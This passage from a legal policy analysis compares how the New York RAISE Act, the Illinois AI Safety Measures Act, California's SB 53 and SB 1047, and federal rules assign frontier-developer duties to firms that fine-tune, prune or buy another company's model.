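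The distillation category is gone, so a model trained only on a larger model's output now counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. For a pruned model, the clause on the original training run appears to include all of the parent's compute, so if a developer prunes its own 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model, the smaller model is probably still a frontier model.

New York also differs from California in three ways that could affect a firm that modifies another company's model:

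- **Rulemaking:** An office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, so it could settle which reading applies without waiting for a court. It would still have to stay within the wording of the statute.
- **Related companies:** The definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The office could use it to add up compute that two subsidiaries had divided between them. SB 53's list of definitions has no such entry.
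- **Registration:** Large frontier developers have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill with the amendments, also sets a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without the required disclosure. The section requires that disclosure only from large frontier developers, so the fine doesn't apply to a company merely because it fine-tunes or uses such a model. The wording leaves this unclear because it refers to "any person" and the Act doesn't define a large frontier model.

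The same section calls for a new disclosure when ownership of a frontier model changes. A buyer of the weights inherits the model without training it, so the buyer doesn't appear to be a frontier developer under either reading unless it also takes over the company that trained the model or trains a frontier model of its own.

Registration opened in time for the January deadline, and on 17 November 2026 the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. If companies known only for fine-tuning other developers' models appear on it, their presence would show that some lawyers consider the broad reading a real risk, but not that the reading is correct, since a cautious company might register anyway.

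### Illinois and the missing words

Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test as the California and New York laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, unlike those laws, the act also requires an annual independent audit of large developers.

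The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the first chamber approved, used the same counting clause but a shorter definition of a frontier developer. The definition covered a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, and did not mention compute that the person has used.

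Without those words, the broad reading is easier to defend. "Using computing power" could describe everything that went into the model, including another company's original run. The narrow reading is still possible, because the phrase could also describe what the person does when training. The phrase would again be redundant if every frontier model met it automatically. The choice of reading matters more here than in California, because on the broad reading of the engrossed text, a company with $600 million in revenue that fine-tuned another developer's model would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

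### How earlier rules dealt with modified models

California's first attempt, SB 1047, had a separate category for modified models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the June 2024 version. A covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A model fine-tuned from a covered model also qualified if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer.

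Below that amount, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept some responsibility for it. Before training, the developer had to have a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance that neither the model nor any derivative the developer produced would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before release, it had to take reasonable measures to prevent derivatives from causing such harm. It also had to be able to shut down the model and any derivatives it controlled, but not other derivatives.

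This left less doubt about who was responsible for a lightly modified model. But a developer can't supervise everyone who downloads its weights, so it might decide not to publish them. The fixed amount also affected models unevenly, since it was 30% of the compute of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the EU's one third, but only 6% for one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. And it applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, so it didn't address a firm that started from a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and added 4 × 10²⁵.

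Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to any compute threshold, whatever its rule for counting compute inherited from earlier models.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to this order. The order had no rule for fine-tuning, so it left open whether a company that modified another company's model had to count the original training run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

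In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, it announced plans to rescind the rule. An export control applies to whoever sends the weights abroad, so responsibility depends less on who trained the model.

Future federal rules could also change how states treat modified models. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it has to follow any federal definition as far as doing so fits the purposes of SB 53. A federal definition that assigned responsibility for modified models could therefore lead California to change its own.

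The table applies each rule to the two main examples. It uses the June 2024 version of SB 1047 and the engrossed version of the Illinois bill.

| Rule | Another firm adds 10²³ FLOP to a 2 × 10²⁶ model | A developer takes its own model from 9 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Firm has no duties on the narrow reading; it is a frontier developer on the broad one | The developer |
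| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53, unless the state adopts a rule | The developer |
| Illinois law, from January 2027 | Unclear, with a stronger case for including the firm | The developer |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Original developer keeps some responsibility for the derivative | Probably the developer, if training cost over $100 million |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | Unclear for the firm | Probably the developer |
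| Export-control rule, rescinded | Probably whoever exports the new weights, if the original weights are unpublished | Whoever exports the weights, if they are unpublished |
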